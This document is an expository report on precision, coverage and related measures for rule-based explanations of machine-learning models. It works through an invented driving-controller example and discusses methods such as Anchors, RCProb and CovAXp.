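# Precision and coverage in rule-based explanations, and how threshold splits fragment rules

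## What a rule explains, and what precision and coverage mean

A rule-based explanation describes a model's behaviour in statements of the form "if these conditions hold, the model outputs this". The model is usually too large for anyone to read directly, but each statement is short. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explained a model made of 400 decision trees that predicts whether a loan will turn out bad. One of their rules is that if the applicant's FICO score (a common American credit score) is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan.

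A reader of that rule can predict what the model will do with a new applicant without running it, as long as the rule is reliable and the applicant's score is that low. Precision measures this reliability as the share of cases satisfying the rule's conditions that have the output the rule predicts. Coverage measures how often the rule applies, as the share of cases in a stated population that satisfy its conditions.

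An invented example, small enough to count by hand, illustrates both ideas. A driving controller has made 1,000 decisions, each based on the car's lane offset x and its speed v. The offset is zero or negative when the car should move right and positive when it should move left. The controller brakes whenever v is above 20. Otherwise it steers right if x ≤ 0 and left if x > 0. The decisions divide as follows.

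| | v ≤ 20 | v > 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 400 (steer right) | 100 (brake) | 500 |
| x > 0 | 400 (steer left) | 100 (brake) | 500 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

### Rules, rule lists and trees

A condition is one test on one feature, such as "v > 20". A rule joins one or more conditions by AND and assigns an output. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) writes this as A → y, where A is the conjunction of conditions and y is the predicted class. In that paper, each condition checks whether or not a feature is above a threshold. Such a rule applies to a region of the input space. If x and v are the axes of a chart, the rule "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right" applies to the lower left block.

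One rule rarely describes a whole model, so people collect several into a rule set, which has no order. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, favour this form because a reader can understand each rule without the others. Some cases satisfy no rule, so the set needs a fallback, an output for everything the rules leave out. Other cases satisfy two rules with different outputs, which is a conflict that requires a tie-break. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common class as the fallback and broke ties in favour of the rule that performed best on the training data. In their experiments, 14% to 22% of cases needed either the fallback or a tie-break.

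A rule list avoids conflicts by putting the rules in order. The entry *Decision List* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining gives the procedure: try the rules from the top, predict the output of the first one that applies, and use a default if none does. The whole driving controller fits in one such list: if v > 20, brake; else if x ≤ 0, steer right; else steer left. The list is compact, but the word "else" hides a condition. The middle line means "if v ≤ 20 and x ≤ 0, steer right", so someone who reads it alone will expect the car to steer right whenever x ≤ 0, and will be wrong in 100 of 500 cases. Lines further down a longer list have more hidden conditions, since each line is used only when none of the lines above it applies.

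Decision trees also store rules. Starting at the root, a tree applies one test at a time, and each result leads down a branch to another test or to a leaf, which gives the tree's output. *FIRE* (2023) explains that each test compares a single feature with a threshold, and that a tree with at most d tests in a row has at most 2^d leaves. Because only one path leads from the root to any given leaf, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) can treat each leaf as a rule. The rule joins the conditions along that path with AND and predicts the leaf's output, which is the most frequent class among the cases that reach it.

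Take a tree for the controller that asks about lane offset first and speed second. Its four leaves give four rules:

- x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right
- x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake
- x > 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer left
- x > 0 and v > 20, so brake

Every case lands in exactly one leaf, so these rules leave no gaps and never conflict. They also reproduce all 1,000 decisions. A tree that splits on speed first does the same with only three leaves, because cases with speed above 20 need no further split. The tree that starts with lane offset splits the braking rule in two and adds to each half a test on x that has no bearing on braking. A standard learning algorithm, which picks one split at a time, would grow exactly this tree from these data.

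Rules need not keep the shape of the tree they came from. Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, extracted rules from trees, generalized each one and then refined the collection. He reported that the result was usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, showed that lists with at most k conditions per line can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more.

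### Rules that are the model and rules that describe one

A set of rules can make decisions itself or describe the decisions of another model, and the same rule is judged differently in each case. A rule that diagnoses diabetes is correct when the patient has diabetes, whereas a rule that explains a diagnostic model is correct when the model outputs "diabetes", whether or not the patient has it. Suppose the driving controller brakes at a speed of 25 on an empty, straight road, where no sensible driver would. The rule "v > 20, so brake" correctly explains that decision even though braking there is poor driving. From here on, "output" means the output of the model being explained.

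An interpretable model that imitates another model is a surrogate. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines the task of explaining a whole model as finding a predictor that mimics the original and that people can understand, such as a tree or a set of rules. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) cautions that the surrogate is still a different model from the one it imitates. It may reach the same outputs in a different way.

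Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people who make consequential decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. Her argument depends largely on whether an interpretable model can perform well enough. For data in tables, it often comes close. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their rule sets on bail, school and medical records and scored within about one to three points of a 50-tree random forest on a standard 100-point accuracy measure (the area under the ROC curve). The case for interpretable models is much weaker for text and images, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that almost no interpretable rule-based system suits them. Rudin's argument applies easily to the driving controller, because the three-line list reproduces every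 recorded decision and could arguably replace the controller.

Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation describes all of the model's behaviour, as the four rules from the tree do. A local explanation starts from one decision and gives a rule that this case satisfies. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a language model had classed as positive, Ribeiro and colleagues give the rule that if the words "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive". They required 95% precision.

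*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes another local method, LORE, which trains a decision tree on cases labelled with the black box's outputs and reads the rule off the path that the case in question follows. LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which lead to a different output. In a credit example from *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), the rule for the decision has four conditions, one of which is a credit amount above 836. A counterfactual rule keeps the other three conditions, changes the amount to 836 or less, and gives the opposite decision.

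The case for local rules is that a complex model may behave simply in one neighbourhood even when no short description fits it everywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a simple global imitation misleads its users because they cannot tell where it is faithful to the model. A local rule at least specifies where it applies. It also applies to every other case that satisfies its conditions, so it has a coverage just as a global rule does. A rule that lists every feature value of a case will always be correct for that case but will tell the reader almost nothing about any other.

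### The measures

Let n be the number of cases in the population, N(A) the number that satisfy a rule's conditions, N(y) the number with the output the rule predicts, and N(A, y) the number that satisfy the conditions and have that output. The table shows how to calculate each measure for a deliberately bad rule about the controller, "x ≤ 0, so brake".

| Measure | Formula | "x ≤ 0, so brake" |
|---|---|---|
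| Support | N(A) | 500 |
| Coverage | N(A) / n | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Precision | N(A, y) / N(A) | 100 / 500 = 20% |
| Recall | N(A, y) / N(y) | 100 / 200 = 50% |

Support is a count, and the other three measures are shares. Precision is the share of covered cases that end in braking, and recall is the share of braking cases that the rule covers, so the two have the same numerator but different denominators. Coverage does not depend on the output. The measures constrain one another, because precision × coverage and recall × N(y)/n both equal N(A, y)/n, which is 10% here.

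Ribeiro and colleagues state the same ideas as probabilities. They draw artificial variants of the case they want to explain. Precision is the probability that a variant that satisfies the rule gets the same output as the original, and coverage is the probability that a variant satisfies the rule. Other papers measure precision and coverage over different populations, and some use "coverage" for what this report calls recall, so two published figures with the same name may not be comparable.

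Fidelity applies to an explanation that makes a prediction for every case, typically a whole rule set with its fallback. It is the share of cases for which g(z) = f(z), where g(z) is the explanation's prediction for case z and f(z) is the model's output. High fidelity can overstate how much the rules explain. Suppose the only rule is "v > 20, so brake" and the fallback is "steer right". The explanation agrees with the controller in 600 cases out of 1,000, a fidelity of 60%, but the rule covers only 200 of those 600. The other 400 agreements come from the fallback, which gives no reason for its prediction.

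Association rule mining, an older field that looks for regularities in data such as shopping records, calls precision "confidence". Its "support" is usually a share of all records instead of a count, and often includes only the records that match both the conditions and the output. "Lift" is precision divided by the overall frequency of the output. The rule "x ≤ 0, so brake" has a lift of 20% / 20% = 1, which means that the controller brakes as often when x ≤ 0 as it does overall.

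### Two additions that look alike

Textbooks describe a trade-off between precision and coverage. According to the chapter *Decision Rules*, more features in the condition "can achieve higher accuracy, but lose support". Adding a condition can never raise coverage, since a case that fails the shorter rule also fails the longer one, and it may or may not raise precision. Two rules about the controller show this.

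| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0, so steer right | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| v > 20, so brake | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| v > 20 and x ≤ 0, so brake | 100% | 10% | 50% |

The steering rule is wrong for the 100 cases in which the car is going too fast and the controller brakes. Adding the condition "v ≤ 20" removes exactly those cases, so precision rises from 80% to 100% and coverage falls from 50% to 40%. The rule still covers every right turn.

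The braking rule is already right every time, so adding "x ≤ 0" leaves its precision unchanged. The added condition removes 100 cases that the rule predicted correctly, which halves both coverage and recall. Covering those cases again requires a second rule, "v > 20 and x > 0, so brake", so two rules with two conditions each replace one rule with one condition.

Adding a condition to a rule raises its precision exactly when the rule is less precise on the cases the condition drops than on the cases it keeps. This is because the rule's original precision is the average of its precision on the two groups, weighted by their size. For steering, precision was 100% on the 400 kept cases and 0% on the 100 dropped cases, so the new condition raised it from 80% to 100%. For braking, precision was 100% on both groups, so the new condition left it unchanged.

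With real models, the two effects are hard to separate by eye. *ReasonX* (2026) compares its own method, which reads rules from a surrogate tree, with Anchors over 100 test cases. Requiring higher confidence from Anchors made its rules longer and reduced their coverage, as the trade-off would suggest. Yet the ReasonX rules were on average more precise and more general. This suggests that Anchors lost some coverage without gaining precision, though averages can't show whether that happened for any particular rule.

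A rule's length is also not a reliable sign of how many conditions it needs. Ribeiro and colleagues show a nine-condition rule for a man whose income a model predicts to be only just above $50,000 a year. They say the rule is long because almost any change to his details would flip the prediction. All nine conditions may be needed, but they include "husband", "married" and "male", and in real census records a husband is nearly always also listed as married and male. A couple of the conditions may therefore add no more precision than the lane offset adds to the braking rule. Readers cannot tell from a rule's wording which conditions improve its precision and which only narrow it, and the rest of this report addresses that problem.

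## Measuring a rule without fooling yourself

Counting can separate a condition that improves a rule from one that only narrows it, but the counts depend on several choices. It helps to make them in this order:

1. Decide what the rule should match, the true label or the model's output.
2. Decide which population of cases the figures describe.
3. Count on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in finding the rule.
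4. Report the uncertainty along with the percentage.
5. Compare precision with the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that has the predicted output.

### Labels or outputs

Obregon reports a case in which the first choice changes the result. His data describe 90 patients treated for warts with liquid nitrogen. He trained an ensemble of decision trees on most of the patients to predict whether the treatment would succeed, then used an existing method called RuleCOSI+ to condense the ensemble into a short rule list. The first rule predicts success for patients aged 50 or under who were treated within about eight months of the wart's appearance.

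Seven of the 18 held-out patients satisfied this rule, and the treatment worked for six of them, so the rule's precision against the true labels is 6/7, or 86%. But the rule list agreed with the ensemble on all 18 patients, so the ensemble must have predicted success for all seven. The rule's precision against the ensemble's output is therefore 100%, and a rule meant to explain the ensemble should be judged by this second figure. Obregon calculates precision against the labels and reports agreement with the ensemble separately, as fidelity.

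The choice also affects how easy it is to get more data. A new label may require treating another patient and waiting for the result, while a new output only requires running the model. Anyone with access to the model and a supply of realistic cases can therefore test an explanatory rule on as many cases as they like.

### Which cases go in the denominator

The rule "v > 20, so brake" has at least three coverage figures, depending on whose definition one uses.

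| Population | Cases that satisfy the rule | "Coverage" |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded decisions | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Decisions in which the controller braked | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Artificial variants of one braking decision | about 600 of 1,000 | about 60% |

Obregon uses the first definition, with the training records as his population. Shusaku Tsumoto uses the second in a paper on medical diagnosis that Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues (2004) included in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*. His "coverage" is recall, and he calls precision "accuracy". Recall matters to him because, if every patient with a disease has a certain symptom, a doctor can rule out the disease when the symptom is absent. In a ten-patient example in the paper, both patients with common migraine have throbbing pain, and so does one patient with classical migraine. The rule "throbbing pain, so common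 migraine" therefore has 100% coverage in Tsumoto's sense, although it applies to only 30% of the patients and has 67% precision.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the third definition. A simple stand-in for their sampling method starts with one decision made at a speed of 25 and creates 1,000 variants. Half keep the speed of 25, and the other half get a speed picked at random from the records, where one in five speeds is above 20. About 500 + 100 = 600 variants satisfy the rule. This figure would change if more or fewer variants kept the original speed, even if the rule and the controller stayed the same.

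Rule lists are harder to measure because each "else" implies that the earlier conditions were not met. In the driving list, the rule for steering right covers 500 cases with 80% precision if one counts every case with x ≤ 0, but 400 cases with 100% precision if one counts only those left over by the braking rule. Obregon counts training records the first way and held-out records the second.

Precision depends on the population too. The rule "x ≤ 0, so steer right" is 80% precise because one in five of the recorded decisions was made at high speed. Its precision would be 40% on a motorway where three in five decisions were made at high speed, and 100% in a car park where none were. The longer rule "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right" would be 100% precise in all three populations. When a rule's precision against a model's output changes a lot between populations, the rule is probably missing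 a condition.

Artificial variants can also include cases that never occur. Suppose a second version of the controller also reads the gear and, because of a defect, steers right instead of braking when the car is in reverse at a speed above 20. No car in the records reverses that fast, so the rule "v > 20, so brake" is still 100% precise there. But suppose one record in ten has the car in reverse, and someone creates variants by picking speed and gear separately. One in ten of the fast variants will then be in reverse, and the rule's precision will fall to 90%. That figure would mislead a passenger who wants to predict what the car will do on the road, but it could be useful to an engineer worried about a faulty gear sensor.

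### The best of many candidates

A search for rules may score thousands of candidates and keep those with the highest precision, some of which scored well only by luck. Suppose 100 candidates each cover 10 different training cases, and each has a true precision of 80%. Each candidate has a 0.8^10 chance, or about 11%, of being right on all 10 cases. About 11 candidates will therefore have a measured precision of 100%, and the search will keep them. On new cases they will be right 80% of the time, the same as the rejected candidates.

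Luck affects the scores of broad rules much less. If each candidate covered 200 cases, the chance that even one would look perfect would be practically zero. As Obregon recounts, Jensen and Cohen showed in 2000 that the top-scoring candidate's score in a sample is, on average, higher than its true score.

RuleCOSI+ found six rules in the wart data, not counting the fallback, and each was right on every training record it covered. On held-out patients, the rules were right in 14 of 17 cases. We would expect this drop if the search had favoured rules that fit the training data by chance, but Obregon notes that his experiments do not separate that effect from other possible causes.

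Held-out cases give a fair estimate because the search did not use them. The estimate is no longer fair if someone scores many rules on these cases and reports only the best, because that is a second search. Measuring the best rule then requires fresh cases.

### How much a perfect record proves

Even on held-out cases, a rule with no errors may have a true precision below 100%. A Wilson interval gives the range of true precisions that fits the count reasonably well. Let N be the rule's support, p its observed precision, and z a constant that is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The lower end of the interval is

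[p + z²/(2N) − z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

For a rule with no errors, p = 1 and the formula shrinks to N/(N + z²), or about N/(N + 3.84).

| Support, with no errors | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 25 | 87% |
| 5 | 57% |

Adding "x ≤ 0" to the braking rule cuts its support from 200 to 100 cases and lowers the bottom of the interval from 98% to 96%. If further irrelevant conditions split the rule into eight equal pieces, each piece would have 25 cases and the bottom of its interval would be 87%. The controller is as predictable as before, but each piece alone gives much less evidence of that. RuleCOSI+ uses this effect to simplify rules. It calculates an upper limit on a rule's error with a similar formula and removes conditions as long as the limit keeps falling.

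The interval treats the cases as independent, but consecutive decisions by one car on one stretch of road are not. Two hundred braking decisions from a single long descent may amount to only a handful of separate tests. The interval also doesn't account for selection. If 100 candidates again each have a true precision of 80%, but now have 25 cases each, there is roughly a 31% chance that at least one has a perfect record. Its interval would start at 87%, above the true value.

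### The base rate

Two rules about the controller, "x ≤ 0, so steer right" and "x ≤ 0, so do not brake", each have a precision of 80%. The controller steers right in 40% of all cases, so a right turn is twice as likely when the first rule applies. It does not brake in 80% of all cases, whatever the offset is, so the second rule doesn't help the reader predict braking.

High base rates can make useless predictions look excellent. Branco, Torgo and Ribeiro (2015), in *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions*, give the example of a problem where 1% of cases belong to the class of interest. A model that always predicts the other class is right 99% of the time but misses every case that matters. Likewise, a rule for the common class could have 99% precision even if none of its conditions were useful.

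The base rate has to come from the same population as the precision. Among the recorded decisions, 20% end in braking, so the braking rule's precision of 100% is five times the base rate. Among the artificial variants described above, about 60% end in braking because so many keep the original speed, so a precision of 100% is only about 1.7 times the base rate.

### Errors in small rules

Machine learning researchers noticed long ago that narrow rules account for more than their share of errors, which they call the problem of small disjuncts. A disjunct is one rule in a rule set or one leaf of a tree, and its size is the number of training cases it classifies correctly. Holte, Acker and Porter studied the problem on two datasets in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (1989). Weiss extended the work to thirty datasets in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*,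 using a tree learner (C4.5) and a rule learner (Ripper).

On Vote, one of his datasets, C4.5 produced a tree with about fifty leaves, 45 of which had a size below 10. Leaves of size 4 or less accounted for 5% of the correct predictions on test cases and 73% of the errors. The tree as a whole was wrong only 7% of the time, but a leaf picked at random and read as a rule would probably be a small one.

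To compare datasets, Weiss devised a score called error concentration. It is +1 if all the errors come from the smallest disjuncts, 0 if errors are spread evenly, and −1 if they all come from the largest. The average was 0.47 for C4.5 and 0.45 for Ripper. When Weiss made the training sets nine times larger, error rates tended to fall, but error concentration rose in 27 of the 30 datasets. He attributes the rise to the large disjuncts, which become very accurate once there is enough data to learn the common patterns well.

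Those averages come from programs run without pruning. Pruning removes branches or conditions that seem to add little, and it eliminates most small disjuncts. With pruning on, average error concentration fell to 0.38 for C4.5 and 0.21 for Ripper. Seven of Ripper's thirty rule sets had negative scores, so narrow rules are not always the worst in a set.

Pruning makes it harder to get a few very reliable rules. It moves cases from small disjuncts to larger ones, where they cause errors. Over all cases, pruning reduced C4.5's average error rate from 18.4% to 17.5%. But when Weiss used only the largest disjuncts, enough to cover half of the training cases, pruning raised the error rate from 11.4% to 12.9%. Pruning may therefore be a poor choice for an explanation that leaves some cases uncovered on purpose.

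*Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* lists feature noise, label noise, missing features and training set size as factors that can make small disjuncts error-prone when a domain contains rare cases. Some of these disappear when the target is a model's output. A model that always gives the same output for the same input has no label noise, and a rule can use every feature that the model uses. Weiss measured error rates against true labels, so they may overstate the problem for explanatory rules. These rules can still cover too few examples for a reliable estimate of precision, or be selected because they scored well by luck.

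Many programs find a good rule, remove the training cases it covers, and look for the next rule among the rest (Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck, 2023, *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules*). Later rules therefore rest on less and less data, which makes small counts common.

### How RCProb estimates precision for sparse rules

RuleCOSI+ gives each rule a probability equal to its precision on the training data. Over the 23 datasets Obregon tested, more than 70% of RuleCOSI+'s rules, excluding fallbacks, had a probability of exactly 1. His method, RCProb, follows the same overall procedure but replaces training precision with a mixture of two other estimates.

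The first, called an m-estimate, adds a few imaginary cases to the real ones. Let q be the probability that the original ensemble gives to the predicted output in the region the rule covers. The estimate is

(N(A, y) + τq) / (N(A) + τ),

where τ, the number of imaginary cases, is 5 or the rule's support, whichever is smaller. Suppose a rule is right on all 5 of its cases and q is 80%. The estimate is (5 + 4) / (5 + 5), or 90%. If the rule had been right on 200 out of 200 cases, the estimate would be 99.5%, since five imaginary cases hardly matter next to 200 real ones.

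The second estimate uses Naive Bayes. For each possible output, it multiplies the output's overall frequency by the frequency of each of the rule's conditions among cases with that output, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These frequencies come from the whole training set, with a small correction that keeps them from being exactly 0 or 1, so the estimate can be stable even if very few cases satisfy all the conditions together. For the driving controller, it gives 99.0% for "v > 20, so brake" and still gives 99.0% when the irrelevant condition x ≤ 0 is added.

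Naive Bayes assumes that the conditions are independent among cases with the same output. If a rule tested the car's speed in both kilometres per hour and miles per hour, the method would count the same evidence twice and produce an overconfident estimate. Obregon acknowledges this weakness, which the m-estimate is partly meant to offset.

RCProb gives Naive Bayes a weight of N(A) / (N(A) + 50) and the m-estimate the remainder. Naive Bayes therefore gets 9% of the weight for a rule with 5 cases and 80% for a rule with 200. One might expect the reverse, because a well-supported rule's own record is good evidence, which leaves little need for an approximation. Obregon's main justification is that raising the constant above 50, which gives the m-estimate more weight, made the probabilities worse in his tests.

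RCProb also uses Naive Bayes during the search, to decide which rules to combine and which conditions to drop. In the wart data, this changed the second rule on the list. RuleCOSI+ predicted failure for patients who waited longer than about eight months, were older than 16.5 and had a wart area above 25 square millimetres. RCProb dropped the area condition, which raised the rule's training support from 22 to 33 and lowered its training precision from 100% to 91%. RCProb gave the shorter rule a probability of 0.875. On held-out patients, the longer rule was right 6 times out of 8 and the shorter one 8 times out of 10. These numbers are far too small to choose between the rules, but they show that the longer rule's perfect precision in training was a poor guide to its precision on new patients.

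Obregon tested the method more broadly on random forests and gradient boosting machines, two common kinds of tree ensemble, using datasets of 90 to 17,898 records. His main measure was log-loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the actual outcome. RCProb reduced log-loss by a median of 72% for random forests and 63% for gradient boosting. It also used about 39% fewer rules, though each rule had more conditions on average, and he detected no significant difference in classification performance or fidelity.

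The log-loss improvement is less dramatic than it looks. A wrong prediction made with a probability of 1 would incur an infinite penalty, which Obregon caps at about 34.5, while the same mistake made with a probability of 0.95 incurs a penalty of about 3. Much of the improvement probably comes from avoiding a fairly small number of extreme penalties. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Brier score, which uses squared errors and has no such extremes.

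Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, also achieves much of the gain. It adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number learned from cases set aside for the purpose. On six datasets with random forests, it cut RuleCOSI+'s average log-loss from 1.14 to 0.29, while RCProb scored 0.25 without the extra cases.

RCProb still overestimated the precision of rules that applied to fewer than ten held-out cases. Its probabilities for these rules exceeded their precision on those cases by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 19 to 21 points for RuleCOSI+. Anyone who plans to rely on such a rule should still test it on more cases.

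## Finding one rule that is precise enough

Anyone looking for a rule has to decide how much coverage to give up for precision. One approach is to set a minimum precision, written τ, and look for the rule with the most coverage among those that meet it. (In RCProb's formula, τ meant a number of imaginary cases.) Another is to combine precision and coverage into a single score and keep the rule that scores highest.

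With a fixed minimum, the value of τ can change which rule is chosen. Of the two earlier rules for steering right, only "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20" passes at τ = 95%. At τ = 75%, "x ≤ 0", which is 80% precise, also passes and is chosen because it covers more.

### How Anchors searches

Anchors, the method Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, applies a fixed minimum to explanations of single decisions. Several later methods speed it up or try to improve on it. It looks only at rules that the case being explained satisfies, but there are usually too many of these to test. A case with 12 features satisfies 4,096 rules if each feature offers one condition, and a review with 50 different words satisfies about 10^15. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time:

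1. Start from the empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one condition that is true of the case.
3. Create variants of the case that satisfy each candidate, run the model on them, and count how often the output stays the same.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision.
5. If any of the ten reliably meets τ, record the one with the most coverage.
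6. Add another condition to each of the ten and repeat, discarding any candidate that covers no more than the recorded rule. Stop when no candidates remain.

Suppose the controller braked with x ≤ 0 and v = 25, and the variants follow the proportions in the 1,000 records. In the first round, "v > 20" has a precision of 100% and "x ≤ 0" has a precision of 20%. Anchors records "v > 20", which covers 20% of cases. The only longer candidate, "v > 20 and x ≤ 0", covers 10%, so Anchors discards it and returns "v > 20", without the irrelevant condition on x.

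Keeping ten candidates, a technique called beam search, protects against early mistakes. Suppose a warning light comes on when exactly one of two sensors fires, and each sensor fires half the time, independently of the other. Neither reading alone helps predict the light, but the two together determine it. A search that kept only one candidate per round could easily drop both readings in favour of some slightly informative condition, and could not return to them.

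### Deciding which candidates to sample

Anchors has to run the model on every variant, so it is designed to avoid wasting variants on clearly bad candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at an unknown rate, and the player wants to find the best arm in as few pulls as possible. Here an arm is a candidate rule, a pull is one variant, and a payout is an output that matches the original.

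An older strategy samples all the remaining arms equally and discards the worst one by one. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) traces it to Paulson in 1964. Anchors uses KL-LUCB (LUCB stands for "lower and upper confidence bounds"), an adaptive strategy that uses the results so far to choose what to sample next. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared the two strategies in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013) and found strong evidence in favour of adaptive sampling.

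To find the single best candidate, KL-LUCB keeps an interval of plausible precisions for each one. At each step it picks the candidate with the highest observed precision and, among the others, the one whose interval has the highest upper end. It draws one more variant for each of these two and updates their intervals. It stops when the upper end of the second candidate's interval is no more than a tolerance ε above the lower end of the first's. Candidates that are clearly less precise get few variants. Anchors uses a version of this procedure that finds the ten best candidates.

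The "KL" refers to the way the method calculates the intervals. Let p be a candidate's observed precision after N variants. The interval contains every true precision q for which

N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β.

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly q fits the observed p. A larger β makes the interval wider and so more likely to contain the true precision. With β = 3 and 60 variants, a candidate with no errors gets an interval from 95% to 100%, and one that was right half the time gets about 35% to 65%. KL-LUCB checks its intervals repeatedly, which increases the chance that at least one will be wrong, so it uses a β that rises slowly as sampling continues.

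Anchors then compares the chosen rule's precision with τ. If τ falls inside the rule's interval, Anchors draws more variants until the whole interval is on one side of τ. This can take a long time when the true precision is close to τ. At β = 3 and τ = 95%, a rule right every time needs about 60 variants, but one right 96% of the time needs roughly 2,700.

### What the guarantee covers

Anchors aims to return a rule A that satisfies

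P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 95% and δ to 5%. A returned rule may therefore be wrong for up to 5% of variants. The outer probability accounts for random sampling, so there is also a chance of up to 5% that an unlucky sample let through a rule that is wrong more often than that.

The guarantee applies to the variants, and real cases may differ from them. Ribeiro and colleagues measured their rules on test data for three kinds of model and three datasets (income, reoffending and loans). Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and was below 95% in two of the nine combinations. A minimum on precision does not prevent a rule from being very narrow, and coverage varied much more than precision, from 1.1% for a neural network that predicted reoffending to 28.6% for a logistic regression that predicted bad loans.

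Anchors guarantees only that the candidates it keeps in each round are probably within ε of the best available precision, so it can still miss the widest rule. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 10 percentage points, which allows irrelevant conditions into a rule. Suppose a rule is 92% precise, one additional condition would raise it to 100%, and another would leave it at 92%. The two candidates are only 8 points apart, so KL-LUCB may select the useless one. The beam holds ten candidates, so the useful one will often survive too, but when there are hundreds of possible conditions, useless candidates could fill all ten places.

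### What Anchors returns for text

A useful test of an explanation method is to apply it to a model simple enough that we already know the right explanation. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, did this for the text version of Anchors. They analysed an idealised form of the method that checks every possible rule, and confirmed their main results with the official code.

The code differs from the 2018 description in two ways. By default, it looks for the shortest rule that meets τ instead of the one with the most coverage, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and often there is no collection of documents to calculate it from. It also makes variants by replacing each word outside the rule, with probability one half, with a meaningless placeholder, whereas the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar ones.

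Lopardo and colleagues then studied linear classifiers, which add up the weights of the words in a document and predict "positive" if the total is high enough. In their setting, a word's weight is its coefficient multiplied by its inverse document frequency, which is larger for words found in fewer documents. They proved that, to a good approximation, idealised Anchors starts with the word that has the largest positive weight and adds the next largest until the rule meets τ. Those words contribute most to the prediction, so the explanation is faithful to the model. But if two words have equal coefficients, Anchors adds the rarer one first, and a rule about a rare word applies to fewer documents.

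The official code followed this pattern best when the classifier was unsure. Lopardo and colleagues compared the code's rules with the words their theory predicted, dividing the number of words the two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. For a logistic model of restaurant reviews, this overlap averaged 0.69 over all positive reviews and 0.82 over those the model gave a probability below 75%. For film reviews, the figures were 0.32 and 0.59. When the classifier is confident, many short rules meet τ, and the code picks among them more or less at random. The same pattern appeared in neural networks when Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficients with the network's sensitivity to each word.

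They also found that Anchors can omit a word from an explanation because the document repeats it. Suppose a model predicts "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears four times, all four copies disappear from 1 in 16 variants, so the rule "good" is about 94% precise. That is below the precision threshold, so Anchors has to include both words. If "very" appears five times, all copies disappear from only 1 in 32 variants, so the rule "good" is about 97% precise and Anchors returns it alone. Someone who reads that rule will wrongly expect the model to class "The food is good" as positive.

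Lopardo and colleagues proved that the idealised version never includes a word the model ignores. This proof doesn't cover the official code, which uses estimates from a limited number of variants, so it may return some words that the model ignores.

### Reusing earlier searches

Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes for each explanation. Explanations of larger models can take much longer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors* that a single explanation can take several hours in some settings, mostly because of the sampling.

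Their method saves the broad, imprecise rules that Anchors produces partway through a search. When a similar case arrives, it replaces each condition in the saved rule with the closest match in the new case. If a saved rule for one review contains "best", for instance, the new rule might contain "nice". It then removes conditions that contribute little and continues the normal search from there. On Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, this made Anchors 8.74 times as fast and reduced the number of samples by 87%.

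Another way to save time is to avoid a new search for each case. *ReasonX* reads its rules from a tree built in advance and was roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as Anchors.

### Searching for a small rule with no exceptions

*Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) criticises Anchors for allowing a rule to cover cases where the model gives a different output. The paper's method, CovAXp, uses a fixed sample of cases with known model outputs. By default, it returns a rule with no exceptions in that sample.

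CovAXp begins by listing, for every sampled case with a different output, the features on which that case differs from the one being explained. A rule that keeps the original value of at least one feature from every list excludes all of these cases. Finding the smallest such set of features is hard in general, so as a shortcut CovAXp favours features that appear in many of the lists and whose values are common among cases with the same output. The score it uses for this is called "feature coverage" in the paper, which is different from the coverage of a rule.

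CovAXp also checks that each feature excludes at least one case that no other feature in the rule excludes. For the braking decision, suppose each feature has two possible values, one on each side of its threshold. The 800 decisions with other outputs all differ from the braking decision in speed, and 400 of them also differ in lane offset. Speed alone excludes all 800, so adding lane offset would exclude no more. The check removes irrelevant conditions, but only those that can be identified from the sample.

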